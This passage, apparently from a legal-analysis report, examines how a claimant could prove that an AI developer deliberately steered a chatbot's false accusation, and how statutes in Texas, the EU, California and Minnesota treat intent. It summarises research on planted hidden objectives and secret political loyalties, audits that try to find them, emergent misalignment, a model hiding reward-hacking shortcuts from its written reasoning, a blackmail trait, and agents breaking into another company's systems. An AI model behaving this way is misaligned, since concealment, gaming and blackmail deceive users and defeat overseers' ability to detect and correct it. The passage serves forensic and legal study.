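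Product liability law deals with similar chains of suppliers. The maker of a component is normally liable if the component was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product and this made the product defective. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Conway let the mother pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component of the chatbot. A developer that only sells access to a model without defects would be harder to hold liable on this theory than one whose engineers helped write the deployer's prompt.

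If several parties are at fault, a jury usually assigns each a percentage. Suppose an image causes $200,000 in therapy bills and lost earnings and $800,000 in distress, and the jury assigns 50% of the fault to the user, 20% to the deployer and 30% to the developer. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer owes $300,000, and the victim must find the anonymous user to collect another $500,000. In a California personal injury case, any defendant may have to pay all of the financial loss but only its own share of the distress, so a negligent developer would owe at most $440,000.

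Intent can remove that limit. In *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020), a case about a sheriff's deputy who battered a man during an arrest, California's Supreme Court held that intentional wrongdoers can't use the limit to reduce what they owe for distress. A developer that intended the harm could therefore have to pay the full $1 million, even if the jury put most of the fault on others. The court didn't decide whether recklessness also removes the limit.

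A developer that is careless about other people's intentions can owe almost as much. Under the Restatement's rules on dividing fault, a defendant that negligently failed to protect someone from a specific kind of deliberate wrong must cover the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. In a state that follows this rule, a developer that didn't want users to undress strangers in images, but should have stopped them, would owe $800,000 of the $1 million.

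## What evidence could show that an output was deliberately steered?

A claimant who wants the heavier liability that comes with intent has to prove that intent. This requires evidence of what people at the developer wrote, tested, read and decided before the answer appeared, because a screenshot of the accusation isn't enough.

### Which records prove the most

These are the main kinds of evidence, starting with the most direct proof of steering:

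| Evidence | What it can prove | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts and their edit history | Someone ordered certain words or a slant, and when | Some developers publish current prompts; the history usually needs discovery |
| Internal messages | Why someone wanted a change, and whether they knew a claim was false | Discovery, apart from leaks |
| Fine-tuning data and instructions to human raters | Which tendencies the developer rewarded | Public documents give an outline; the rest needs discovery |
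| Test results from before release | Which tendencies the developer knew about | Developers publish a selection; the rest needs discovery |
| Responses to complaints | What the developer knew from a certain date | The complainant has the letters; discovery shows who read them |
| Published behaviour specifications | What the developer said it wanted | Public |

The first evidence to look for is a line in the system prompt, because a person wrote it and the model received it. The edit history usually records which account changed the text and when. If it shows that someone added the accusation on Friday, and users began seeing it that evening, the shop owner hardly needs an expert witness to prove that the output was steered. The text alone proves less because it doesn't show who wrote it. Outsiders saw some of the edits to Grok's prompt in 2025, but only xAI could say who had made them.

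A prompt also doesn't show whether its author knew the accusation was false. An internal message might, for example if a manager wrote, "He has no record, but leave it in." Messages rank second because people also write about things they never do. An engineer who tells a colleague that the chatbot ought to go after the owner has shown a motive, but the owner must still find a change to the prompt, the data or the model that carried it out.

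Fine-tuning data is harder to interpret because, as Graham and colleagues found, harmless-looking examples can add up to a slant. The instructions a company gives its human raters may be more revealing because they state what the company wanted to reward. Google DeepMind researchers reported in a post that most safety-relevant behaviour in Gemini came from pre-training combined with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and not from the later stages that reward or penalise its own answers. This suggests requesting the pre-training and supervised fine-tuning records first, though the researchers warn against assuming that the finding holds for other companies' models.

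Public documents rarely go into that much detail. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes the fine-tuning set as "vetted instruction tuning data" together with human preference and tool-use data, which is too general to reveal a slant. Outsiders can sometimes test for a particular document. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses models' tendency to predict text from their training data better than other text. If the owner suspects that a developer trained its model on a certain false article, an expert can compare the model's prediction errors on that article with its errors on similar ones. This normally requires the probabilities the model assigns to words, which chatbots seldom display. A positive result also wouldn't show that anyone chose the article deliberately, because developers collect false articles along with other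 text from the web.

Developers publish many of the tests they run before release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on harmful manipulation and on "specification gaming, cheating and overreach", and Anthropic published more than 120 pages about its Claude 4 models in 2025. The unpublished results may matter more in court. Suppose an internal message thread includes a spreadsheet showing that a model makes up crimes about members of one group twice as often as about other people, and the next message approves the launch. The thread would be good evidence that the developer knew about the bias, and perhaps that it was reckless, but it wouldn't show that anyone wanted the bias. Test records can also help a developer's defense, because a company that looked for a bias and tried to remove it probably didn't plant it.

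A company's responses to complaints are important evidence of what it knew but weak evidence of steering. Adams noted in *Starbuck v. Google* that refusing to retract a false statement can support an inference of actual malice, but a company may ignore a letter because its support team is overworked. Published specifications are the weakest evidence because a developer with a secret purpose would leave that purpose out of them. They become more useful after discovery, when they can be compared with internal instructions. If a company publicly promised neutrality but privately told its raters to mark down one party's arguments, the contradiction suggests that it was hiding something.

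### Testing a chatbot from outside

The owner can start testing before discovery. The simplest test uses matched prompts, which differ only in the name or the political party. The tester first writes neutral questions that don't mention crime, such as "What is known about the owner of this shop?", and then chooses perhaps 20 other shop owners with roughly as much information about them online. The tester asks every question about every person many times, starting a new conversation each time because earlier messages influence later answers. Finally, someone blanks out the names and a second person counts the false accusations.

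Suppose the model accuses the owner in 60 of 400 answers, or 15%, while the average for the other 20 people is 2%. Random variation between answers can't explain such a large gap, but differences between names might. If three of the 20 have rates of about 13% and the rest have almost none, the average is still 2%, and the owner may be one of several people whose names happen to prompt accusations. If all 20 have rates between 1% and 4%, something about this owner is unusual.

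A tester can check for a general slant by inventing a shopkeeper and calling them a Republican in half the prompts and a Democrat in the other half. Because the shopkeeper is invented, reputation can't explain any difference in the outputs. Starbuck's complaint instead relies on a single pair of prompts about two real people.

An outsider can do this kind of test reasonably well. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two categories, with different degrees of bias between two groups. They varied what a simulated auditor could see and how many questions it could ask. The accuracy of the auditor's estimate depended more on the number of questions and on computing power than on access to the classifier's internal workings. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because a chatbot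 is much more complicated than these classifiers.

In a second test, the tester looks for the cause by asking the same questions with the full system prompt, with no prompt, and with only the suspicious line removed. Many developers make this possible by letting programmers use a model without the consumer product's system prompt. If deleting the line cuts the accusations from 15% to 2%, the line is causing most of them. If the rate stays at 15%, the cause is probably training or the web pages that the product fetches, and the tester can check the latter by turning off web search. The model offered to programmers may differ from the one in the app, so a test on the actual product, with the actual prompt and under a court's supervision, would be much better evidence.

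The tester can also compare versions. If the March version accuses the owner in 2% of answers and the April version in 15%, the owner's lawyers know which weeks of edits and training records to demand. An update can change many things at once, so the date alone doesn't identify the cause. A developer can investigate further than an outsider. In a 2026 post on its alignment research blog, Anthropic says its researchers looked at how "nearby runs or ablations" changed a model's behaviour. An ablation removes one component to see what difference it makes. The shop owner's expert might ask for a version trained without one suspicious set of examples, although a judge might consider this too expensive for a large model.

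None of these tests can show intent. A rate of 15% against 2% could result from a planted instruction, a real fraudster with the same name, or a false news article in the training data. Other facts sometimes reveal the purpose. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) cites research showing that Chinese models have political censorship built into their weights, the learned numbers that determine their output. Refusals that followed the Communist Party's line persisted even in versions that people had modified to remove them. The refusals alone prove only a tendency, but few people would call them an accident, largely because the Chinese government openly requires developers to police political content.

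Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts treat a system's observable "goal-directedness" as a proxy for intent, then trace responsibility back to the developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users who shaped it. They present this as a way of organising evidence and don't suggest that the system has a guilty mind. The proposal works well when somebody gave the system its goal, but training can also produce a consistent aim that nobody chose. This happens often enough that inferring intent from behaviour is unsafe without supporting records.

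### Audits of models with something to hide

Researchers have tested how well investigators can find deliberate steering by planting it in a model themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had one team train a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known biases in the reward model (the software that scores answers during training). The team also trained the model not to reveal what it was doing. Four other teams, who didn't know the objective, then investigated the model.

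*AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), reports that three of the four teams found it. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes their success largely to samples of the training data, and reports that the team without the data failed. That team could only send the model questions and read its answers, as Goyal and colleagues explain. A shop owner is in much the same position before legal discovery. The investigators also had an advantage over the owner, because they knew there was something to find.

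Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale with 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These included subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations about AI safety. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about the behaviour at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

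With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generated many varied passages of text for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest kind of model and 22.2% for the hardest. The investigating agent was a small model, and a stronger one might do better. But at these rates, failing to find a planted behaviour is weak evidence that the developer didn't plant one.

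In these tests, tools that examined a model's internal activity did worse than the best ways of questioning it. This seems to conflict with Marks and colleagues' result, but none of the tools gave the agent the original training data, which may matter more to an investigator than access to the model's internal workings. A third experiment, in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), supports this. Outside questioning rarely exposed a planted loyalty to one politician, while screening the training data did. A matched-name test also worked once the testers knew what to look for. The loyal behaviour appeared in 18% of answers about the right politician and in 4% to 8% when they substituted others. The shop owner's lawyers would therefore do better to ask for the training examples before asking for a copy of the model.

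### Bad behaviour that nobody sought

A developer accused of planting a hostile tendency can point to experiments in which one appeared by accident. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* summarises the best-known result, in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code became broadly "misaligned", behaving badly on subjects unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar effect from risky financial data, which raised the rate of misaligned answers by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B from zero to 40.7%. The model's score on an honesty test also fell, from 56.3% to 46.2%. Someone who saw only the finished model could easily suspect that its makers had wanted it to be malicious in general.

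Such accidents are not inevitable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found emergent misalignment consistently in only two of 12 open models, and larger models were more prone to it. Stopping the training earlier usually prevented it while preserving more than 90% of the performance the training was meant to add. A developer that blames emergent misalignment may therefore avoid a finding of intent but still have to explain why it didn't check the model partway through training, which is a question of negligence.

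Experts still dispute what causes this broad misalignment, and the answer could affect a verdict. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces it to a small part of the model's internal activity linked to the character the model adopts. Broad misalignment appeared in 27.7% of the judged outputs, and in none when the researchers removed that part during fine-tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes two rival explanations, one based on the intent that the training data implies and the other on the training process. If models pick up the intent implied by their data, a developer that chose malicious-looking examples had more reason to expect misalignment. The measured rates also change substantially depending on which judge and threshold are used to score the same outputs, so opposing experts could honestly give a jury different figures.

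A model can also inherit behaviour from another model. Developers often use one model, the teacher, to write training examples for the next. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits in a version of Gemini, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a highly contrived test. They traced both traits largely to the teacher. Dropping certain prompts from the training set did not remove the traits, but having a different teacher answer those prompts did.

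A model can inherit traits from training data that looks harmless to anyone reading it. In the hidden-signals experiment, a misaligned teacher model wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers deleted any that contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the rest could still make another model misaligned. In an earlier test, the same researchers used a system prompt to give teacher models particular traits. A developer could in principle pass on a trait deliberately in this way, using a training set with no hostile sentence in it. Lawyers who ask for fine-tuning data should therefore also ask which model wrote it and what instructions that model had.

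Google has described an accident that made a model less open about its behaviour. It had a penalty for shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, and it mistakenly applied this penalty to the reasoning that the model writes before its answer (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). According to figures from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), references to shortcuts fell by 61% during the run, while signs of them in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

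The run was small and was not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the scoring system no longer had access to the reasoning, the references stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. An outside auditor who had only the finished model might conclude that Google had trained it to conceal its shortcuts, but Google's training records would show that this was a mistake. The episode is also a reason to distrust a model's written reasoning as an explanation of its behaviour, since a penalty can change what the model writes without improving what it does.

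Researchers are developing better tools for tracing what causes a model's traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. An expert could use such measurements to show that a certain reward had made a model more hostile. A lawyer would still need separate evidence that somebody chose the reward to produce that effect.

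### What a model's account of itself is worth

A statement like Gemini's alleged admission about Starbuck is evidence only if the model has information about its own design, the statement reflects that information, and the question did not supply the answer.

Models seem to have some information about their own tendencies. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models often admitted to planted behaviours when asked directly, until further training taught them not to. The researchers take this as a sign that the models were aware of the behaviours. Models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it admitted it more readily than models that had learned it from examples, perhaps because the documents had given them words to describe it. But the admissions were about behaviour. To know why a company wanted a behaviour, a model would need information about the company's staff,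 which it would have only if that information appeared in its training data, the prompt or a source it can search.

The same study found that attempts to make models more honest could produce false confessions. When the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers, the models often confessed to misalignment they did not have. The investigator followed false leads, and its success rate dropped from 35.5% to 22.3%.

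Leading questions can have a similar effect. In one test by Lamerton and Roger, the auditing agent was given the politician to mention and the sort of user to imitate. With these hints, in 20 conversations with the smallest model, it found loyal-looking behaviour 40% of the time after the loyalty training and 70% of the time in the original model, which had never had that training.

A user who asks Gemini why Google programmed it to lie about Starbuck has already suggested that Google did. In a fair test, the tester would ask neutral questions in new conversations, with web search turned off so that the model couldn't repeat news reports about the lawsuit. Newer versions might have been trained on those reports, so the tester should use the version that made the admission. The tester would then ask the original leading question about a dozen other people, including some invented ones. If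 Gemini also says that Google programmed it to lie about the invented people, its admission about Starbuck is not evidence of deliberate steering.

Statements about the system prompt deserve more attention, because the prompt is part of the model's input and, as Sutradhar and Roger found, the model may reveal that a claim came from it. A chatbot's statement that its instructions call the shop owner a fraudster may still be wrong, but the owner's lawyers can easily check it against the real prompt.

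### An admission and a log entry compared

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, helps to show how much more a record can prove than an admission. In its simplest form:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is if the accusation is true than if it is false.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that chatbots have made false accusations against 10,000 people, and that developers deliberately targeted 100 of them. Before seeing any evidence, the chance that a particular victim was targeted is 1%. Suppose also that leading questions produce an admission from the chatbot in 60% of the targeted cases and 40% of the others. An admission is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the victim was targeted. There would be 60 admissions in targeted cases and 3,960 in untargeted ones, so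 the chance that a victim with an admission was targeted is 60 in 4,020, or about 1.5%.

A log entry can be much stronger evidence. Suppose the edit history shows that someone added the victim's name to the system prompt shortly before the accusations began. Suppose also that such an entry appears in 50% of targeted cases and 0.5% of others, for example because an engineer was trying to write a filter. The entry is then 100 times likelier under targeting. It appears in 50 targeted cases and about 50 untargeted ones, so the probability of targeting is about 50%. Reading the added line would probably show whether the victim was targeted. If the line is ambiguous, an internal message that is 20 times likelier under targeting would raise the probability to about 95%, assuming the message is independent of the log entry.

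Repeated admissions from one model aren't independent evidence. They come from the same set of habits, so the tenth adds almost nothing to the first. Someone who treated ten admissions as independent and multiplied together ten factors of 1.5 would wrongly calculate a probability of about 37%.

The results also depend on the starting figure. If it were 10%, perhaps because the victim had been in a public feud with the developer's chief executive, the admission would raise it to about 14% and the log entry to about 92%. On the original figures, a complete edit history that never mentions the victim would cut the 1% roughly in half. The lack of an entry would be stronger evidence against targeting if targeting nearly always left one, which depends on how carefully the company keeps its records.

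### Keeping the records and getting them

A useful archive would hold every version of the system prompt with its author, approver and time, along with the fine-tuning sets, the instructions to raters and to teacher models, and a log of who handled each complaint. Prompts and instructions take up almost no space. Copies of retired models take up more, but without them nobody can run matched-prompt tests on old versions. An innocent developer has a good reason to keep all this, because it may be the only way to prove that an output it is accused of steering was an accident.

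American litigants must preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be well before anyone files one. A letter from the shop owner's lawyer threatening to sue would normally be enough. Under the federal rules, a judge may let a jury presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive its opponent of them. If the party was merely careless, the judge can only repair the harm to the other side's case.

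Courts can also order a company to keep particular records. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York, handling copyright suits by The New York Times and others, ordered OpenAI to retain ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this overrode its users' privacy choices, and the court lifted the general duty to retain output that autumn. The shop owner could use such logs to find out how many people saw the accusation, but not who caused it. To learn who caused it, the owner needs an order that also covers prompt histories and training records.

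Developers often object that these materials are trade secrets, and the objection has some force. Goyal and colleagues point out that deeper access can expose private information and business secrets, and that outsiders have extracted training data and copied models just by asking questions. But American courts usually protect a trade secret by restricting who sees the document, and seldom allow it to be withheld altogether. A judge can limit access to outside lawyers and experts, who may have to read the files on a computer with no internet connection. Judges also weigh a request's burden against its likely value. That favors a small request, such as the edit history of every prompt that mentions the owner, over a demand for the whole pre-training set, which is enormous and unlikely to reveal anyone's purpose. European law has its own disclosure duties.

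Claimants should prefer a court order to an investigation whose terms the developer sets. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, Goyal and colleagues report. The researchers could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

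Even under a court order, a developer might run the tests itself and hand over the results. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers and a dishonest developer, who sometimes reported the answer to a different question from the one the auditor had asked. Seeing the classifier's internal activity was decisive in catching the substitution. The owner's expert may therefore need some access to the model after all, to check that the developer answered the questions the court approved.

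## How do statutes and regulations use developer intent?

Laws differ in how much evidence of purpose a case needs. Some recent laws apply only if the developer meant to do something forbidden, so a case under them may depend on finding a prompt or message that shows this intent. Others apply to the result, regardless of what anyone intended. Legislators mostly wrote these laws with harms other than false accusations in mind, which can matter as much to the shop owner as the mental state the laws require.

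### Forbidden aims in Texas

Texas has the clearest example of a law built on intent. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act came into force on 1 January 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The act, which the Texas Legislature passed as *H.B. No. 149*, bars anyone from developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage a person to" commit physical self-harm, harm someone else or engage in crime. The act doesn't define intent, but "aims" suggests purpose. A company that designed a chatbot to hold users' attention, knowing that it would drive a few of them to self-harm, would probably not have broken this rule, because its aim was to hold their attention, not to encourage self-harm.

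The act also forbids developing or deploying a system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class", such as a race, sex or religion. Under the act, "a disparate impact is not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate". A disparate impact occurs when a practice affects one group more than others, whether or not anyone planned it. Test results showing that a chatbot made up more crimes about members of one religion would not prove intent without further evidence, such as a hostile internal message. Political opinion is not a protected characteristic under the act. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that Texas law already prohibited intentional discrimination, so this part of the act changes little.

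Two provisions are even narrower because they require a "sole intent". One covers systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfakes. It would not apply to a company that builds a general image generator and tolerates its abuse to win subscribers, because that company has another purpose.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and must first give the company 60 days to correct the violation. A company that corrects it and explains how in writing avoids a lawsuit. Otherwise, the company faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that a court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one the court considers incurable, with further daily penalties if the violation continues.

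Under one of the Texas act's defences, a defendant is not liable if it discovers a violation through its own testing, or through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred. Read literally, this defence could allow a letter like the shop owner's to protect the developer, although the same letter counts against it in a defamation case. The defence makes sense for a company that learns of a rogue employee's work and stops it, but much less when the managers chose the forbidden aim themselves, and a court may well refuse to apply it to them.

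### The federal government as a customer

President Trump's order of 23 July 2025 on "woke AI" also depends on intent, but it governs only what federal agencies buy. The Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) sets out two principles for the language models agencies may buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be truthful, with no reference to intent. The second, ideological neutrality, includes the rule that "Developers shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs". The rule exempts judgments that the user asked for or can readily see.

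That rule applies only to a slant that is both deliberate and hidden, so neither an accidental bias nor a deliberate slant that the developer discloses would break it. The order's first example doesn't clearly fit. It describes an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers, which matches the behaviour of Google's Gemini in early 2024. Google explained at the time that it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Google had chosen the general tendency but hadn't intended the historical errors.

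Suppliers show that they comply mainly by handing over documents. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the guidance that the White House budget office issued that December, tells agencies to request at least four things:

- the policy on acceptable use of the model
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, known risks and test scores
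- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

None of these would normally reveal a hidden purpose. An agency that wants more assurance may also request the system prompts, an account of training steps that affect accuracy, and the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. It may also ask about any changes made to comply with non-federal rules, such as those of a US state or a foreign country. It should avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable.

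The contract must allow the agency to terminate if the supplier refuses to correct a violation, and the order then requires the supplier to pay for removing the model. This makes the rule easier to enforce than its wording suggests, because an agency would struggle to prove what a developer intended during training but can easily show that it reported a problem and the supplier refused to fix it.

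Merve Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism is serious because a company that had hidden a slant in its model would also write the documents meant to rule it out. Lying in those documents would be risky, however, because the False Claims Act penalises contractors for knowingly or recklessly false statements that are material to payment, and the guidance tells agencies to make these requirements material. The Department of Energy (2026) made the guidance part of its purchasing policy in May. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

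### "The objective, or the effect"

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some practices outright. The first ban, which has applied since February 2025, covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to one they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else.

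The words "or the effect" mean that the regulator does not have to prove what the company intended. Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to maximise the length of conversations, and the model learns to tell lonely users that their friends secretly despise them. Some users cut off their families and become seriously ill. In Texas the attorney general would have to show that the company aimed to encourage self-harm or another listed result, whereas a European regulator could rely on what happened to the users. The European act's preamble confirms that a violation does not require anyone to have intended the significant harm.

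Purpose still matters because the word "purposefully" describes the technique. The company could reply that no employee chose the lies about friends and that the model found them on its own. In guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind courts, the European Commission reads the ban more widely, to include manipulative techniques a system has picked up in training. That reading suits a ban that covers effects, but it means that "purposefully" adds little, and the EU's Court of Justice has not yet had to decide the question. Subliminal techniques do not raise this problem, because "purposefully" does not apply to them. Under the preamble, it also may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from outside factors that the company could not reasonably foresee or control.

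Intent matters again when a regulator sets the fine, because one factor it considers is whether the violation was intentional or negligent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### European liability without fault

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets victims claim compensation, which fines do not provide. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a medical chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug and a patient falls ill, the developer cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful or did not intend the answer.

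Claimants in many European countries have no equivalent of American discovery, so the directive also helps them get evidence. Once the patient has presented enough to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet mandatory safety requirements or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the illness, is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

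A developer can also escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The test is what anyone could have known, so failing to look for the defect does not protect the developer. In 2026, a developer could not easily argue that nobody could have discovered that its model invents answers.

The directive would help the shop owner much less than the patient. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost private data, but not lost customers or a damaged reputation. A developer could also argue that its chatbot's answer is information, which the preamble excludes from the meaning of "product". Under the old directive, the Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their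 skin for hours instead of minutes. That argument is weaker for a chatbot, because the software that generates the answer is itself a product, but courts have not yet decided this. The Commission proposed a separate directive to help people prove fault in other claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The shop owner therefore depends on national law, as the publishers did in Munich.

### A defence that California removed

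California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new liability, and a plaintiff must still prove every part of the claim, including any mental state it requires. The defendant may still present evidence about causation, what it could foresee and other people's share of the fault.

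The statute bars a developer from arguing that "the model made up the conviction by itself" but allows it to argue that "no reasonable developer could have prevented the model from making up this conviction", even though both arguments rest on much the same facts. The statute probably matters most for causation. Without it, a developer might claim that the model's unpredictable behaviour broke the chain between the developer's conduct and the harm, as a stranger's unforeseeable crime sometimes does. The statute makes the developer base its defence on its own choices instead.

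The table shows how the Texas act, the first ban in Article 5 and AB 316 would apply to the four versions of the false accusation. The entries are predictions, since no court is known to have applied any of the three to a case like this.

| Scenario | Texas act | EU AI Act, manipulation ban | California's AB 316 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen error | No violation, because nobody had a forbidden aim | Probably none, because an invented fact is not in itself a manipulative technique | Developer cannot blame the model's autonomy, but the owner must still prove fault |
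| Reported error | No violation, because knowledge is not a forbidden aim | Probably none, though leaving a known falsehood in place looks more deceptive | Same rule, and the owner's letter helps to prove fault |
| General slant | Possible only if the developer meant to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class | Possible if the slant deceives users and the harm is significant | Developer cannot say that the model chose the accusation alone, but can dispute whether it was foreseeable |
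| Ordered statement | Usually none, unless the order also had a forbidden aim | The likeliest violation, if customers act on the lie and it seriously harms the owner | Makes little difference, because the order already ties the developer to the words |

Of the three laws, the Texas act depends most on intent. It would usually not apply even if an employee ordered the chatbot to call the owner a fraudster, because ruining a business with a lie is not one of the aims the act forbids. The owner would have to sue for defamation instead.

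### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota went further than California and passed a law that doesn't require any mental state. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program to "allow a user" to nudify an image with it. Nudifying means altering or generating an image so that it realistically shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The law exempts software that takes substantial technical skill to use. A depicted person can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages, and the state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

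xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It described the law as strict liability in its complaint, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports. Liability depends only on whether a user manages to create a forbidden image. xAI argued that a business whose users made 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion, according to TechSpot. That figure multiplies every image by the maximum penalty, and a court could set a far lower one for a company that had tried hard to prevent them.

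In a brief, the Minnesota Attorney General responds to the concern about strict liability by pointing out that xAI reported suspending 50,000 accounts in 2026 and sending more than 70,000 reports to the national centre for missing and exploited children. The state argues that a company able to count illegal uses so precisely can't "play the proverbial ostrich". This is a good answer in xAI's case, but it is an argument that xAI knew about the illegal uses. It does not explain why a small developer with no warning should face the same penalty. A court might soften the law by interpreting "allow" to require some knowledge or control, though the state doesn't propose that in its brief.

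On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). He also thought that a company that feared irreparable harm would not have waited nearly three months to sue. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) notes that he did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. He therefore did not rule on whether the state may omit an intent requirement.

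His refusal stood for four weeks, until the federal appeals court for the region put the law on hold on 2 October while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) adds that the order was a single sentence without reasons, so it doesn't show what the judges think of strict liability. No later ruling is known as of early December. The attorney general is the only defendant, so it is somewhat unclear whether the order would also stop a victim from suing.

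The Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* records that the EU's own ban, in new provisions of Article 5, became applicable on 2 December 2026. The ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that altering a picture does not count as manipulation if the change exposes no more of the person's intimate parts and does not affect the nature of any sexual activity shown.

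### Federal bills and federal lawsuits

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let people sue AI developers in federal court over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product, or an unreasonably dangerous product. None of these claims requires proof that the developer wanted the harm. Unlike the European directive, the bill as introduced counts financial and reputational injury as harm, so it could help the shop owner. Intent matters mainly for deployers, who would be liable as developers are if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. States could still pass stronger protections. Congress has not enacted the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

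The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill. That December the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it found onerous. The Commerce Department missed its 11 March 2026 deadline for the list, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, and no federal statute that generally displaces state AI laws is known to have passed since.

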